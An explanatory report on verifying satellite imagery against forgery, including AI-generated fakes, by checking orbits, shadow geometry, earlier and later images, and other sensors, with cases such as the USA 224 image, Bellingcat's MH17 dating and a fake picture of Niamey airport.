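The best-known use of this method confirmed that an image was genuine. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a picture of an Iranian launch site where a rocket had exploded. The picture was so sharp that some experts thought a drone or spy plane had taken it. Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) explains how hobbyists traced it to USA 224, a secret American satellite whose orbit they knew from watching it through backyard telescopes.

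Michael Thompson, a graduate student, showed that USA 224 had flown over the site shortly after the accident. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, then estimated the viewing angle from the shape of the circular launch pad. A circle seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, and its short axis divided by its long axis gives the sine of the satellite's elevation above the horizon. A ratio of 0.72, for example, means an elevation of 46 degrees. The viewing angle matched the satellite's position, and the shadows of towers around the pad indicated a time of around 2:14 p.m., which also matched. Janes (2019) adds that a commercial Planet image from that day showed smoke rising from the pad.

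### Whether the shadows fit the sun

On level ground, the length L of a shadow depends on the object's height h and the sun's elevation e:

L = h / tan(e)

A 30-metre tower casts a shadow about 36 metres long when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, and about 52 metres long at 30 degrees. At half a metre per pixel, those shadows are about 72 and 104 pixels long, so an analyst could easily tell them apart. The analyst can also measure the shadow's direction, which is especially useful around noon, when the sun's elevation hardly changes but its direction changes quickly.

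SunCalc, a website that Al Jazeera Journalism Review recommends to reporters, shows where the sun stood at a given place and time. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) describes an automatic check for ordinary photographs. Software estimates the sun's position from the shadows, calculates it from the claimed time and place, and accepts the claim if the two positions are close enough.

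Shadows and orbits are more informative together. In the forum thread *Mystery satellite in Google imagery*, a user calculated from the shadows that a picture was taken at 11:19 local time. Two Airbus satellites had passed within a few minutes of each other, but the shadows and viewing angle fitted only the later one. The user still had to assume the date was right.

Shadows are poor evidence of the date an image was taken. The sun's height at noon changes by at most 0.4 degrees from one day to the next, and it is nearly the same in late April as in late August. Many imaging satellites also pass over at about the same local time each day. If a forger put today's date on last week's picture, the shadows would probably look right.

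The measurement also needs suitable objects. *Shadow Detection and Geo-tagged Image Information Based Strategic Infrastructure Characterization* (2017) requires at least one distinct vertical edge and a clear shadow, which a picture of empty desert may not contain. Slopes also change the length of shadows. If the ground falls away from the sun at 5 degrees, the tower's 52-metre shadow becomes about 61 metres long when seen from above. An analyst who ignored the slope could wrongly call a genuine picture fake.

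An added object can be easier to check because its neighbours show what its shadow should look like. If a 10-metre hangar casts a 12-metre shadow, a 15-metre hangar beside it should cast an 18-metre shadow in the same direction. This check works even if nobody knows when the satellite took the picture.

### What changed before and after

Most large structures leave signs during construction and after people start using them. If a hangar appears in an image, images from previous months should show foundations and building materials, and later ones should show vehicles and worn ground. These signs would be missing if a forger had added the hangar to only one image.

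In the MH17 case, Bellingcat estimated the true dates of the Russian ministry's pictures by comparing them with a series of other images, without having to find altered pixels. One picture, which the ministry dated 14 July 2014, showed vegetation that had gone by 2 July. The vegetation had a gap that was visible on 19 June but not on 30 May. The satellite must therefore have taken the picture between 30 May and 2 July, and Bellingcat settled on early June. Plough marks and the positions of parked vehicles also contradicted the ministry's dates.

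Comparing a new image with older ones works only if the older ones are real. *Geospatial Trust Is Hard to Win and Terrifyingly Easy to Lose* (2026) quotes Ed Parsons, who used to work at Google, calling Google Earth a "baseline truth layer" for investigators, emergency services and courts. If someone altered Google Earth's images, a comparison could make a fake look genuine or a genuine image look fake.

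### What other sensors recorded

Radar, heat sensors and radio receivers measure different things from an optical camera, so a forger has to fake several kinds of evidence consistently. Adam Maher, who runs the analysis company Ursa Space Systems, told SpaceNews that customers compare optical images with radar, open sources and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. If a picture shows a tanker at a pier, AIS should normally show it there too.

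A mismatch between a satellite picture and a ship's AIS radio signal does not prove the picture is false. Logan Williams of Bellingcat told the Columbia Journalism Review that ships smuggling stolen grain often hide or falsify their positions, so the AIS signal may be the fake. An optical image and a radar image taken minutes apart would be better evidence than either the picture or the AIS record alone.

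Several separate sources gave consistent evidence of a fire at a village market in Niger. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a NASA fire-monitoring system detected active fires over Kokoloko at 1:31 p.m. on 6 January 2026. A low-resolution satellite image from the next day showed burn marks that had not been there on the morning of the 6th, and a sharper Planet image from 20 January showed burned areas along the main road. Three videos showed scorched stalls, some still on fire, and witnesses said a munition dropped from the air had started the blaze. A forger would have had to falsify NASA's data, two sets of satellite images and the videos, and coach the witnesses. Even with all these sources, Human Rights Watch could not identify the drone or the munition.

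### The false picture of Niamey airport

Later that month, on the night of 28 to 29 January, gunmen attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. Images that supposedly showed the main civilian terminal on fire then appeared online (Chopra, 2026, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). According to SpaceNews, news reports of the attack used one of these images.

Vantor could check the online picture because its GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on the 29th. Stephen Wood, who runs the company's news bureau, said his team compared features on the ground and found that the picture was "not even the right airport". Someone had also added the smoke and fire, almost certainly with AI.

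The fake was therefore poor, and an old image of Niamey would have been enough to show that the location was wrong. The same-day image mattered because it also showed the real airport after the attack. Anyone can buy a Vantor overview from that day for 475 Australian dollars plus tax, according to Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026).

Other evidence fitted Vantor's account. A Planet image from the same day showed damaged hangar roofs, and flight-tracking data showed that most traffic had resumed by the next day, according to Channels TV's *What We Know About Niger Airport Attack* (2026). Such a quick return to service would have been unlikely if the main terminal had burned. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* reports damage to at least three hangars at the neighbouring military base, and two airlines said their parked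 planes needed repairs.

The genuine images could also be misread. AFP reported, in a story carried by Channels TV, that the burnt ground and damaged roofs suggested an airstrike, but Crisis Group describes gunmen moving around the site and shooting. A second image can confirm that a roof is damaged without showing the cause.

### Counting independent checks

Four independent checks that each miss half of all fakes would together miss about 6% of them (0.5<sup>4</sup>). But if the checks rely on a colour image, a sharpened version, a list of vehicles and a report on recent changes, all from one supplier, those four products may come from the same exposure. In that case, the checks together would still miss half of the fakes.

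Real checks are often somewhere in between. Let m be the share of fakes that each check misses, n the number of checks, and r the share of fakes for which all the checks succeed or fail together. The share that survives is

r m + (1 − r) m<sup>n</sup>

If r is only 10%, four checks let through 10.6% of the fakes instead of about 6%. Ten more checks of the same kind would lower the figure to about 5.0%, but no number of them could bring it below 5%, because they all miss the same 5% of fakes. Adding one unrelated source that misses half of all fakes would do almost as well as those ten checks, lowering the figure to 5.3%, and a second such source would halve it again.

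The type of fake also matters, since each check is blind to some of them:

| False image | Orbit | Shadows | Earlier and later images | Another sensor, same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old picture with a new date | Fails if no satellite passed at the new time | Fail if the hour or season is wrong | Often expose it | Exposes it if something visible has changed |
| Real picture of the wrong place | Seldom exposes it | Sometimes expose it | Almost always expose it | Almost always exposes it |
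| False object in a real picture | Does not expose it | Expose it if the object's shadow is wrong | Expose it if the object takes long to build | Exposes it if the sensor is sharp enough |
| Wholly synthetic picture | Fails if the caption is careless | Fail if the generator drew them badly | Often expose wrong details | Usually exposes it |

A correct orbit is therefore no evidence that an aircraft shown on a real apron is genuine, and correct shadows from the surrounding buildings are only weak evidence. Only the checks in the last two columns are much use against a good edit, and even those may be inconclusive because an aircraft can arrive and leave between two images.

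### Where comparison fails

Checking an image against a second one can take too long. If a satellite passes once a day, the second image may arrive up to 24 hours after the first, too late for a commander who has to decide within an hour. Cloud can make the wait longer. If cloud hides a site on 60% of days, and each day's weather is independent, there is about a 22% chance that three daily passes in a row show nothing. The real risk is higher because cloudy days tend to come together. Radar works through cloud, but it would not show a scorch mark as clearly as an optical image.

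Wartime limits on commercial imagery cause similar delays, which are worst for people with only one source. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from the unclassified images that the US government buys, CJR reports. Benjamin Strick called researchers' reliance on single vendors "clearly fragile". A buyer who relies on one vendor may be able to check an image against the sun's position and the satellite's orbit, but have no other recent image to compare it with.

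Small edits are hard to detect even with a second source. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) describes how the Washington Post checked Iran's pictures of damaged American bases. The reporters mostly had to rely on Sentinel-2 images for comparison. Of 128 pictures, they verified 109 and excluded 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no manipulation, but a Sentinel-2 image that confirmed a burnt warehouse could not rule out a fake hole added to the roof next door. The reporters allowed for this by counting only one damaged structure per picture when they had no sharp image to compare it with, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several.

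### Whether more images help the defender

Satellite industry executives told SpaceNews that so many images are now available that false claims are easier than ever to expose. Maher said customers can now verify a picture with a second source, and Fischer thought AI was a "net positive" because it also speeds up comparison. Both have an interest in saying so, since they sell the images and the analysis. Still, the argument is sound for anything large that stays in place, because a fake would contradict every genuine image of the site. A defender needs only one good genuine image to expose the fake, but someone has to look at that image, as the Minab strike showed.

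Bo Zhao, who led the Tacoma experiment, expects methods that look for visual flaws or statistical traces to become less reliable as fakes improve, and told SpaceNews that "seeing no longer guarantees belief". Checking orbits and shadows avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a generator's mistakes. Zhao worries more about a society in which people argue about how to handle uncertain images instead of whether a particular one is real, and wants technical analysis combined with records of origin and better public understanding of AI.

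A second image, such as Vantor's picture of Niamey, convinces only people who trust the company that supplied it. Evidence of a different kind can help, since a sceptic who suspected every satellite company could still look up the flights that landed in Niamey the next day.
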